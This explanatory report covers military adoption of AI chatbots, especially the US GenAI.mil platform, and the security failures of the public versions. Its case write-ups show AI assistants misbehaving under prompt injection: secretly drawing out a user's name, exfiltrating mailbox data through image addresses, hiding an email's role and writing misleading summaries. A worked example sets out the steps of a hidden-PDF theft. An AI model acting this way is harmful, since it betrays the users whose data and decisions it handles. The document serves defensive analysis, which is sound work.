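# Military use of AI chatbots and what their public security failures imply

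## Which chatbots do armed forces use, and how do they differ from the public versions?

A military chatbot is a product that lets soldiers, civilian officials and contractors converse with a large language model, which is software that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next. Armed forces began building such tools after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in late 2022, and staff use them mostly for paperwork. In December 2025 the US Defense Department went a step further and opened a website, GenAI.mil, where its workforce of about three million people can use versions of commercial chatbots. The site now offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, which comes from Elon Musk's company xAI. (The department also calls itself the Department of War. President Trump ordered the new name in 2025, though an official change needs an act of Congress, as Vincent (2026), in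 *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, explains.)

The public versions of these products have followed instructions hidden in documents, given harmful answers that their filters should have blocked, presented falsehoods as fact and exposed private data. All of these failures would matter to an army. How many of them a military version shares depends on which parts of the product the military has replaced.

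### The parts of a chatbot

Every chatbot runs on a model, which consists of billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights during training, and they determine how the model responds to a given text. They normally don't change while people use the product, so one conversation does not alter the model used in the next. A developer can copy the weights to another set of computers, and the copy will have the same skills and weak points as the original.

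Ordinary software surrounds the model and holds the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions about the chatbot's role and limits. The software can also fetch documents or search results for the model to draw on, which is called retrieval, and it may connect the model to tools, such as a mail account or a program that runs code. Most products also have content filters, a term that covers both the training that makes a model refuse certain requests and any separate program that checks requests or answers.

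A supply officer might upload a set of transport regulations and ask which shipments now need a colonel's signature. The software first assembles one long text, starting with the system prompt, then any earlier conversation, then the officer's question. Because the regulations may run to thousands of pages, the retrieval software cuts them into passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also turns the question into numbers, then adds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's to the text. If web search is on, it adds extracts from web pages too. The finished text is called the context window, and the model works only from this text and its weights.

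A filter may check the request at this point. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, it computes a probability P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If the chatbot has tools, the model can instead generate a command, such as a search or an instruction to send a message. The software runs the command, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. A chatbot that can act through tools in this way is called an agent. A final filter may check the finished answer before the officer sees it.

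Two features of this process cause most of the problems. First, the model receives the system prompt, the officer's question and text from a stranger's web page as one stream of tokens, and it can distinguish instructions from other text only through its training. Second, the model generates probable text, which is often but not always true.

Four terms for failure are easy to confuse:

- Prompt injection is text that makes a chatbot follow an attacker's instructions; it is direct when the user types it and indirect when someone has hidden it in content that the chatbot reads.
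- A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model gives an answer its safety rules forbid.
- A miss is a harmful request or answer that a content filter lets through, whether or not anyone set out to trick the filter.
- A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact.

The supply officer could encounter all of these problems. A line of white text in a regulation, telling the chatbot to recommend a particular haulage firm, would be an indirect prompt injection. A colleague who presents a question about making explosives as part of a novel's plot is attempting a jailbreak, and if the filter lets the answer through, that is a miss. A confident reference to a paragraph that does not exist is a hallucination, which can happen without an attacker.

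### From home-made tools to GenAI.mil

The US armed forces started with their own tools. The Air Force had NIPRGPT, named after NIPRNet, the Defense Department's unclassified network, and the Army had CamoGPT. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools*, CamoGPT let users upload work documents, save their chats and share a workspace with colleagues, and it blocked inappropriate content. Some units used Ask Sage, a commercial service that gives government customers access to several companies' models. Few staff used generative AI before GenAI.mil. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number at roughly 80,000 and described the models of that period as "homebrew" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

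GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Gemini for Government. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that staff found an unexpected pop-up on their desktops with a link and the words "I want YOU to use AI", and that several feared someone had broken into their network. In a message to staff, Secretary Pete Hegseth said he expected everyone to log in, learn the tool and work it into their routines immediately, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Training seems to have come more slowly. The news site Parameter, which is not a strong source, reported that 26,000 staff had been trained when 1.2 million people had already used the platform.

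The other two products, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, launched on 31 August 2026. The department lists Grok for Government under the supplier name Starshield AI. OpenAI had announced its part in February and spent about half a year preparing a version fit for sensitive data. Some earlier reports, including Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026), placed Grok on the site by Christmas 2025. Officials had signed an agreement with xAI by then, but Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) found no announcement of a formal deployment, and the department's releases date the launch to the end of August. Anthropic's Claude is not on the site because of a dispute over the limits the company set on military use.

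The number of GenAI.mil users grew quickly. The Department of War counted more than one million unique users after two months (*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*) and 1.3 million after five. The figure was 1.5 million by 20 June (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*), and by early July Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was quoting 1.7 million (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

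The figures after that conflict. The department again gave a total of 1.7 million users on 31 August, and Mazol repeated it on 22 September, adding that about half a million people seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. The next day Stanley spoke of up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, and the headline of Graham (2026) is *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. A single week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged in. The 1.7 million figure is more likely to be out of date, since officials had quoted it unchanged for more than two months. On either figure, more than half of the workforce has tried the platform, and if Mazol's estimate is right, about one person in six uses it nearly every day.

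Some of that growth came from orders to adopt GenAI.mil. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) reported that on 28 January 2026 Navy leaders told every Navy organisation and command to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April and to report within 15 days any other generative AI they had or planned. The Marine Corps, which belongs to the Department of the Navy, had issued its own order a week earlier. That order announced the end of NIPRGPT but left CamoGPT and other approved systems available for their intended purposes, so the consolidation was only partial.

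### What staff may put in, and what they use it for

All three products may handle controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that rules require officials to protect. It can include a contractor's proprietary data or details of how a base protects its buildings. The Defense Department's cloud-security level for CUI and other sensitive unclassified data is Impact Level 5 (IL5). A supplier must satisfy both the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency before its model goes onto the platform.

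Clearance for controlled unclassified information (CUI) does not cover all unclassified data. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) bars personally identifiable information, protected health information and classified material from the platform, and the Navy memorandum also bars personal and health data. The Department of the Air Force had barred these from NIPRGPT too, along with export-controlled data.

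The ban on personal data is hard to follow because some of the platform's uses involve named people. Google Cloud (2025) advertised the platform for "simplifying personnel onboarding", and BGR found users who praised it for drafting award packages. A clerk who uses it to write a sergeant's medal citation has to remove the sergeant's personal details first and add them back afterwards, and some clerks will presumably skip this step when they are busy.

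Most of the advertised work is clerical. Google Cloud's examples include summarising policy handbooks, writing compliance checklists and pulling key terms out of contract documents. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists similar tasks. An OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that logistics staff could use ChatGPT to reconcile supply and maintenance updates. Pentagon officials have also used GenAI.mil to produce reports to Congress.

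But unclassified work can be closely tied to operations. Google Cloud's list also includes "detailed risk assessments for operational planning". The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to write a complete operations order for an exercise in US Southern Command's area, according to congressional testimony reported by Military Times. The department says nine writers finished in six weeks a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months, but its comparison doesn't measure accuracy. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they do not want the GenAI.mil models used for combat. An error in a supply table or planning document can still spread well beyond the person who generated it, and the Marine Corps order makes users responsible for checking any output they use.

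### What changes and what stays the same

The military versions differ most clearly in where they run. A defence official told Nextgov that CUI "cannot be on a commercial model", so engineers built the military version of ChatGPT in a separate environment, which OpenAI describes as government cloud infrastructure. Google Cloud describes its own arrangement a little differently, as a "software-defined sovereign cloud" within a commercial cloud that holds IL5 authorisation. That wording suggests that software controls, more than separate buildings, keep military data apart from other customers' data.

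Access also differs. Anyone can sign up for public ChatGPT, while GenAI.mil is for the department's military personnel, civilians and contractors. The Marine Corps order authorises its use on government-furnished equipment. A former defence official told Nextgov that the people who prepare a model for the platform also have to track users and their individual security conditions.

Commercial chatbots have tended to store users' prompts and add them to training data, a major early worry for Pentagon security staff, according to Breaking Defense. A model trained on a document may later reproduce parts of it for someone else. Google Cloud promises never to train its public models on the department's data, and OpenAI promises not to use it to train or improve its "public or commercial models". Neither promise, as worded, covers a model built only for government customers, and it is not publicly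 known whether either company trains such a model on military prompts.

The models themselves differ least from the public versions. Breaking Defense describes all three as modified versions of the publicly available models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the launch that staff would get "the same advanced AI that businesses use every day". In April 2026 the platform received Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Google Cloud's most advanced commercial model, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Government users once waited months for a new commercial model. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics professionals, relays one participant's account that the wait shrank to weeks and then to same-day release.

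It is harder to establish how deep the modifications go. "Modified" could mean that a company retrained the weights for military users, or that it changed only the system prompt, the filters and the hosting. The second reading fits Gemini better, because same-day release leaves little time to retrain and retest a model. The evidence is thinner for ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. The Department of War named no model version in its launch release for either product, and OpenAI's months of preparation would have allowed for more than a change of hosting. Still, OpenAI and the department both describe that work in terms of security and environment, and the department advertised ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience".

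Hosting a military chatbot separately helps keep military text out of the public product, but it doesn't change how the same model responds to the same input. If training has left the model prone to inventing references or giving in to cleverly worded requests, the military copy will behave the same way unless someone has removed the flaw or added a filter.

### Search, documents and agents on the platform

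GenAI.mil also brings in outside text. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) launched Gemini for Government, which *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) describes as "web-grounded against Google Search". The software runs a search and puts the results into the context window so that the model can base its answer on them. According to BGR, these results are cached, meaning they are copies that Google stored earlier, though the official release does not use that word. A stored copy would spare the military network from contacting an unknown website, but it still contains whatever the website's author wrote. Some service members complained to reporters that the platform mixes in these results by default and that this could corrupt their data.

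According to *Perilous Surrender*, a hostile commentary from Savage Minds, ChatGPT Mil has a similar feature called "Offline Search" that supplies citations and that the operator can refresh over time. The name suggests that it too uses a stored collection, but the commentary does not describe how the feature works.

Staff can also have the chatbot search their own documents. The Marine Corps order lists uploading PDF, Word and text files and retrieving information from them. In June 2026 the CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for defence policy, onto the platform (CDAO, 2026). A collection that officials have vetted is safer to search than the open web. For example, the Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, draws on a curated set of approved procedures, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

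The platform also lets people without programming skills build agents. Officials put the number of agents at more than 100,000 in April and again in early July, but the department claimed "hundreds of thousands" in May. Some of these agents can probably change a record or send a message, while others are probably saved instructions for a repetitive task, but the totals do not show how many there are of each. ChatGPT Mil's "custom GPTs" are chatbots that a user has set up in advance with instructions and files, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff can use the product for repeatable jobs such as travel forms. A Pentagon task force that builds tools on GenAI.mil and other platforms worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division on a more ambitious agent, which cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to the task force's leader. What an agent can do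 matters for security because an attacker who gains control of a chatbot can use it only for what its tools allow.

### Chatbots on classified networks

GenAI.mil is an unclassified platform, so users may not enter classified information. Secret material belongs on a separate network, SIPRNet, and top-secret material on another, JWICS. The cloud-security level for secret data is Impact Level 6. "Impact Level 7" is a semi-official term for systems above that (Breaking Defense, 2026).

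The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced at the start of May 2026 that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle had agreed to deploy their AI on networks at both levels. Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) reports that these companies' systems were to replace Claude on those networks. The agreements do not show that the department was already using the systems. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense at the time that some companies had contracts while others were still settling details, and it was unclear how the department would use the tools, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

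Nearly five months later, Mazol still described the deployment as a plan. "We're going to proliferate frontier models", he said on 22 September, naming SIPRNet, JWICS and the even more restricted special access programmes. According to one July report, classified tools from seven of the eight companies were already running on GenAI.mil itself, but that conflicts with the platform's IL5 status, and the report appears to confuse two programmes. The Army's older CamoGPT has a version on the secret network. The department has not said in its public announcements which of the newer commercial chatbots an analyst can use on that network today, or for what work.

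A classified network has no direct link to the public internet, so an outsider would find it harder than on GenAI.mil to get a poisoned web page into a search result. But the documents on it are more sensitive, and the work is closer to combat. The department wants these tools for "warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments".

### Other armed forces

The United States now buys a finished product, while some other militaries reportedly adapt or train models themselves. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. They had built ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions, by further training Llama, a model whose weights Meta publishes for anyone to download. The paper shows how a military can build on a public model's weights without a contract with the company that made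 it, though it does not show that Chinese units use ChatBIT.

In March 2025 the Guardian and the magazines +972 and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, was training a ChatGPT-like model on a huge store of intercepted Palestinian conversations in Arabic. Analysts would use it to ask questions about the people under surveillance. Such a model differs from a public chatbot far more than Gemini for Government does, because its makers chose the training data themselves. It would still generate its answers token by token from whatever text is in its context window.

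## How can a document take control of a chatbot?

A model receives its instructions and everything else in a single stream of tokens, and prompt injection exploits this. If a sentence in a document reads like an instruction, the model may follow it, even though neither the operator nor the user wrote it.

An attacker can word a document so that certain tokens become more probable in the chatbot's answer, even though they can't change the system prompt, the user's request or the model's weights. Developers put markers between these texts and the document, and they train models to give the system prompt priority over text in a document. But the markers are also tokens, and the training makes the attacker's preferred answer less likely but not impossible, because no step in the model's calculation stops it from treating the document as a command.

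### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't work here

Databases have long had a problem that looks almost identical. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. Suppose a personnel website asks for a surname, and its carelessly written code inserts whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor can then type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it, perhaps returning every record it holds.

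Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The program first sends the command with a blank for the surname, and the database determines what the command will do. The program then sends the surname separately, as a value that the database can compare with its records but can't run. This protects against any text a visitor could type, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, warned security professionals not to expect a fix for chatbots like the one for SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In one of his examples, a candidate hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's chatbot, which scores CVs, to approve him for interview. A programmer can keep commands and values apart in a database because the database handles them differently, but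 a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can scan for attacks, train the model to favour real instructions or label the CV as data, but David C argues that all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

David C prefers to compare a chatbot to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the chatbot can then do. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the job may not suit a language model.

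David C's argument is about whether attacks can be ruled out, so it doesn't show how often they succeed, and he says only that a complete fix may never come. Better training could make successful injections rare, but that would be less reassuring than a low rate of accidental faults, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version works. He also worries about timing. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few were protected against it, and it took a decade of break-ins before safer defaults spread.

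### Direct and indirect injection

In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, carried out a simple direct injection on its chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT. He told the chatbot to agree with anything a customer said and to call each reply legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot accepted, but the dealer did not sell him the car. The attacker was the user, and only the dealership could have lost anything. Only authorised staff can use military platforms, so a direct injection there would need an insider or a stolen account.

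Indirect injection is the bigger worry because the attacker doesn't need access to the chatbot. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a mock assistant that could search, handle email and keep notes using OpenAI's models, and they also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search chatbot. For Bing Chat, they put instructions in a part of a web page that browsers don't display. When they opened the page and questioned the chatbot about it in the browser's sidebar, the hidden instructions steered its answers.

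In one session, the hidden text told Bing Chat to obtain the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing the user asked about the weather. The chatbot asked about his plans, and when he mentioned that he was a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under his own name. Later it offered him a link with a code supposedly based on that name. The researchers had not specified any of these tactics. They also found that Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak but followed the same kind of text when it came from a web page.

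After reading a poisoned email, the mock assistant looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the injection to them. An instruction saved in its notes took effect again in a later session. Other researchers have since demonstrated an email worm, Morris II, that carried sensitive information along with copies of its own instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026).

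Greshake and colleagues demonstrated their attacks on 2023 models but did not measure how often they succeeded. The mock assistant's tools returned prepared content, and an attack on a code-writing assistant worked much less well inside larger programs. But the researchers also pointed out that an attacker can poison files that a chatbot searches offline, so cutting the internet connection doesn't by itself remove the problem.

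### A worked example: the logistics officer

Suppose a logistics officer uses a chatbot that can search her mailbox. She has forty messages about late generator parts, and a freight subcontractor has attached a quotation as a PDF. Someone has added a paragraph to the PDF in white type on a white page. (The example is invented, but real attacks have used each of its main steps.)

1. The officer asks the chatbot to summarise the thread and list what she has to do.
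2. The software collects the messages and extracts the text of the PDF. Extraction ignores colour, so the white paragraph comes out like any other.
3. The software puts the system prompt, her request, the messages and the PDF's text into the context window.
4. The hidden paragraph asks for something extra: find messages about fuel deliveries to a particular base, and put the details into the web address of a picture at the end of the summary. The model generates a command to search the mailbox.
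5. The software runs the search with the officer's own permissions and adds the results to the context window.
6. The model writes a good summary and ends it with the picture's address, which now contains dates and quantities.
7. The officer's screen tries to load the picture and so sends the full address to the attacker's server, where the attacker reads the dates and quantities.

The officer sees an accurate summary and perhaps a broken image. She hasn't clicked on anything suspicious. The search tool and the browser worked as designed, and the only fault was that the model treated a paragraph of the quotation as part of its task.

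### Three conditions for theft

The theft required content from an untrusted source, access to private data and a way to send that data out. Security writers, including CraftedSignal (2026), call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but each is hard to remove completely.

The officer's IT staff could first try to block untrusted content by making the chatbot skip attachments and all mail from outside the military. The hidden paragraph would then never reach the model, but neither would the suppliers' messages she needs summarised. Sorting mail by sender can also fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a message that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. It came from a public-sector domain and listed the same mailbox as sender and recipient, so it looked like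 internal correspondence. A colleague could also defeat the rule by innocently forwarding the PDF.

Another option is to let the chatbot read the PDF but limit its mailbox access to this thread, so it can't find the fuel deliveries. The thread itself is still at risk, and it may include remarks about the subcontractor that her colleagues meant to keep private. David C passes on a stricter rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A chatbot reading the subcontractor's PDF could then use only what the subcontractor could use. This gets in the way whenever an officer wants to check a supplier's claims against internal records.

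In the final case, the chatbot can search the mailbox again, but it can't send mail or open web pages, and the software won't load pictures or show links to outside addresses. The model might still find the fuel figures, but only the officer would see them. It is hard to find every route by which data could leave, though. Greshake and colleagues noted that even a search query can carry data, because the attacker may be able to read what the chatbot searches for.

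### A summary that misleads its reader

An attacker may want to influence a decision rather than steal data. Suppose the white paragraph contains instructions to leave out two missed delivery dates and describe the quotation as already approved. The officer reads the summary, sees no problem, and signs the order. Blocking outbound data would not prevent this, because no data leaves the network.

Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat give wrong summaries of search results in this way. They thought the danger was greatest when the user can't easily check the answer, for example because the source is very long or in a foreign language. Those are also the documents people most want summarised.

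Criminals have begun to try this. The hidden text in the phishing email Barracuda reported could make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent, so that the user would open it. Another example from Barracuda is an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's bank details. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the phishing campaign was, and the magazine's account names no victim. But the weakness does exist in at least one major product. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) records a flaw that could let hidden text in files or email manipulate summaries written by Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The flaw has a severity score of 7.1 out of 10.

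Some web pages also carry hidden instructions. Google and the security company Forcepoint found them on live sites, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Some were jokes, such as a request to "Tweet like a bird", while others were meant to redirect search traffic, steal access keys or delete a user's files. CraftedSignal cites a Google study that found 32% more malicious attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025, though that figure doesn't measure how many worked. The cached search results that BGR described on GenAI.mil could include such pages.

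An officer who spots an error in a chatbot's output may not recognise it as the result of an attack, because errors caused by hidden directives can look the same as hallucinations. A study of US military adoption of AI from the Mack Institute at the Wharton School lists both as causes of false output.

### EchoLeak and the later Copilot flaws

Researchers have found most of the public cases and reported them to the manufacturers before any known criminal use. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is among the best documented. The company Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed it step by step in *EchoLeak*.

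The attacker only had to send an employee an email. Copilot could read the employee's mail and any file the employee could open. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, the retrieval software could pull in the attacker's message, and the data then left through a picture's address, as in the logistics officer's case. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click anything, though someone still has to use Copilot.

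Microsoft had prepared for this sort of attack, and each of its barriers failed:

- A program that scanned incoming text for injections missed the email because it read like a normal request to a colleague.
- A filter that removed outside links from answers did not recognise one way of writing them.
- The browser accepted pictures only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside pages on request.

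The email also asked Copilot not to mention it, which hid the source of the trouble from the employee.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published the details in June as CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in a public catalogue of software flaws, and reported no known attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral mention new options for keeping outside messages away from Copilot and a change that strips some links and pictures from incoming content. These measures restrict what reaches the model and what can leave, but they don't give the model a dependable way to tell instructions from data.

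EchoLeak's severity is debatable. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a working commercial system. That seems too strong, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a prompt injection in an email also led to the theft of mailbox data. That attack, which Microsoft blocked in July 2024, required the user to click a link, while EchoLeak did not.

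A November 2025 Defense News article, also run by Marine Corps Times, reported that a researcher had warned Microsoft in October about another Copilot flaw, which might have exposed emails and other sensitive data. The article also mentions a Copilot weakness found by Legit Security. It doesn't describe a fix for either. It includes only a general statement from Microsoft that its staff keep attacking Copilot to find such flaws and monitor it for abnormal behaviour.

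In June 2026 researchers at Varonis, another security company, disclosed SearchLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) explains that one click on a crafted link could expose a victim's email, files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive, and one-time login codes. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to stop it. The link contained the attacker's instructions, and Copilot's search page treated them as the user's query. Labelling documents as untrusted would not have helped, because the instructions didn't arrive in a document.

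Microsoft patched SearchLeak. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 6.5, or medium, partly because the victim had to click, while Varonis called it critical. In August Microsoft patched another flaw that Varonis had found. It also took data through a crafted link, and it affected the personal version of Copilot as well. The summary of that case in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) is AI-generated, so its details need some caution.

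### ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok

The three companies that supply GenAI.mil have had similar problems in their other products. ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make Deep Research find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring software on the user's computer or office network might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis* found no evidence of a campaign against real users.

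The demonstration against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, was much milder. A researcher hid commands in a Google Docs file about horses. When asked to analyse the file, the chatbot replied "Trust No AI". The researcher controlled the answer but did not take any data. The Defense News article describes no specific fix, but it quotes a public response from Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. He called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected attackers to spend considerable resources on it.

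In a case called GeminiJack, an attacker could put instructions in a shared document or calendar entry, wait for an employee's search to retrieve it, and have company data sent to an outside server. Google responded by separating Vertex AI Search, the search service involved, from Gemini Enterprise, according to Help Net Security's account of a Center for Internet Security report.

Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) showed that a malicious web page could extract a user's full chat history, without a click, when the user asked Grok to summarise the page. Adversa AI had reported the problem in June, but Grok was still leaking data when SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) covered it on 20 August. Grok for Government launched on GenAI.mil eleven days later, and nothing published shows whether it had the same flaw.

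### An injection with real victims

The most serious confirmed case of 2026 involved Cline, a popular AI tool for programmers. In December 2025 its developers set up an AI agent, with broad privileges, to sort the bug reports that anyone could post on their public project page. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could use a bug report to take control of the agent, then exploit the project's automated systems to get the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. He had reported this privately and received no answer, so he published his findings on 9 February 2026.

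Eight days later, someone used a stolen credential to release a tampered version of Cline that silently installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the user's computer. The release stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads, although a download doesn't always mean another affected computer.

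The evidence that the credential was stolen is stronger than the evidence for how the thief got it. Cline confirmed in its official advisory that an unauthorised person obtained a publishing token, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. An outside investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), traced the break-in to prompt injection through instructions in the title of one bug report. According to Khan, the vulnerability ended on 9 February, so the thief had probably taken the token by then and waited to use it.

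Cline's developers released a clean version, cancelled the token and changed how they publish updates, according to Rescana. They had also removed the vulnerable sorting agent. The attack reached so far because a stranger's bug report went to an agent whose permissions led, in a few steps, to the software on thousands of other people's computers.

### The warnings from military officers

Current and former officers told Defense News they expected adversaries to try the same thing against armed forces. Liav Caspi, who served in the Israeli army's cyberwarfare unit and co-founded Legit Security, said a chatbot hijacked by prompt injection could delete records or bias decisions. He did not think anyone could prevent injection completely, and advised organisations to limit what the assistant can read and what its user can access.

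The article's example of this approach is Ask Sage, for which the Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million. It lets users restrict which Army data a model can access and keeps that data apart from prompts and outside sources. Caspi compared an attack on such a system to an insider locked in one room. Andre Slonopas, a Virginia Army National Guard member who uses Ask Sage, was confident in the Army's defences but worried about the power and water companies that bases depend on. He described an exercise in September 2025 in which an AI attacker beat a human team, even though the team could watch everything it did. The exercise is better evidence about the speed of AI attackers than about prompt injection, which it doesn't appear to have tested separately.

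Some of these experts have a commercial interest. Caspi's company sells security products, and Nicolas Chaillan founded Ask Sage, which he told Defense News had stopped every attack on it. Army Cyber Command did not answer the reporter's questions because of a lapse in government funding.

As of early October 2026, no armed force or supplier has publicly confirmed a successful prompt injection against a military chatbot. The officers were describing a risk they expected, based on what researchers had done to civilian products. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety, because armed forces have good reasons to keep a successful attack secret and may not notice one that only changes a summary.

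## How often does prompt injection succeed, and which defences work?

No attack on a military chatbot has been confirmed, so the best evidence comes from tests of commercial models. In tests that developers published between July and September 2026, the strongest models followed fewer than 1% of hidden instructions in most settings. Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can keep trying, and many defences that looked nearly perfect against a fixed list of attacks failed once attackers adapted to them. Limits on what a chatbot can access or do are more dependable because they still apply after an injection succeeds.

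### What counts as a success

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Both numbers depend on the tester's choices. In the logistics officer's case, a hidden paragraph in a supplier's PDF caused details of fuel deliveries to be sent to an attacker. A strict tester would count only the runs in which the data reached the attacker's server, while a looser one would count every run in which the chatbot searched for the fuel messages, even if the software then refused to load the picture that would have sent the data out.

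The success rate depends just as much on the denominator. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts from a public competition, of which some 62,000, or 3.4%, succeeded. Its table gives an overall success rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, and a participant could presumably make several attempts in one session.

Rates also vary with the chatbot's task. VentureBeat reported that, in Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

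### One attempt and many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 69 attempts, the chance is about 50%.

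Real attempts are rarely independent, and some published results show how far they depart from independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), the developer's report on the model's tests and risks, gives more figures. The table compares the measured rates with those the formula gives.

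| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan indirect-injection benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% (average) | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% (average) | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios |

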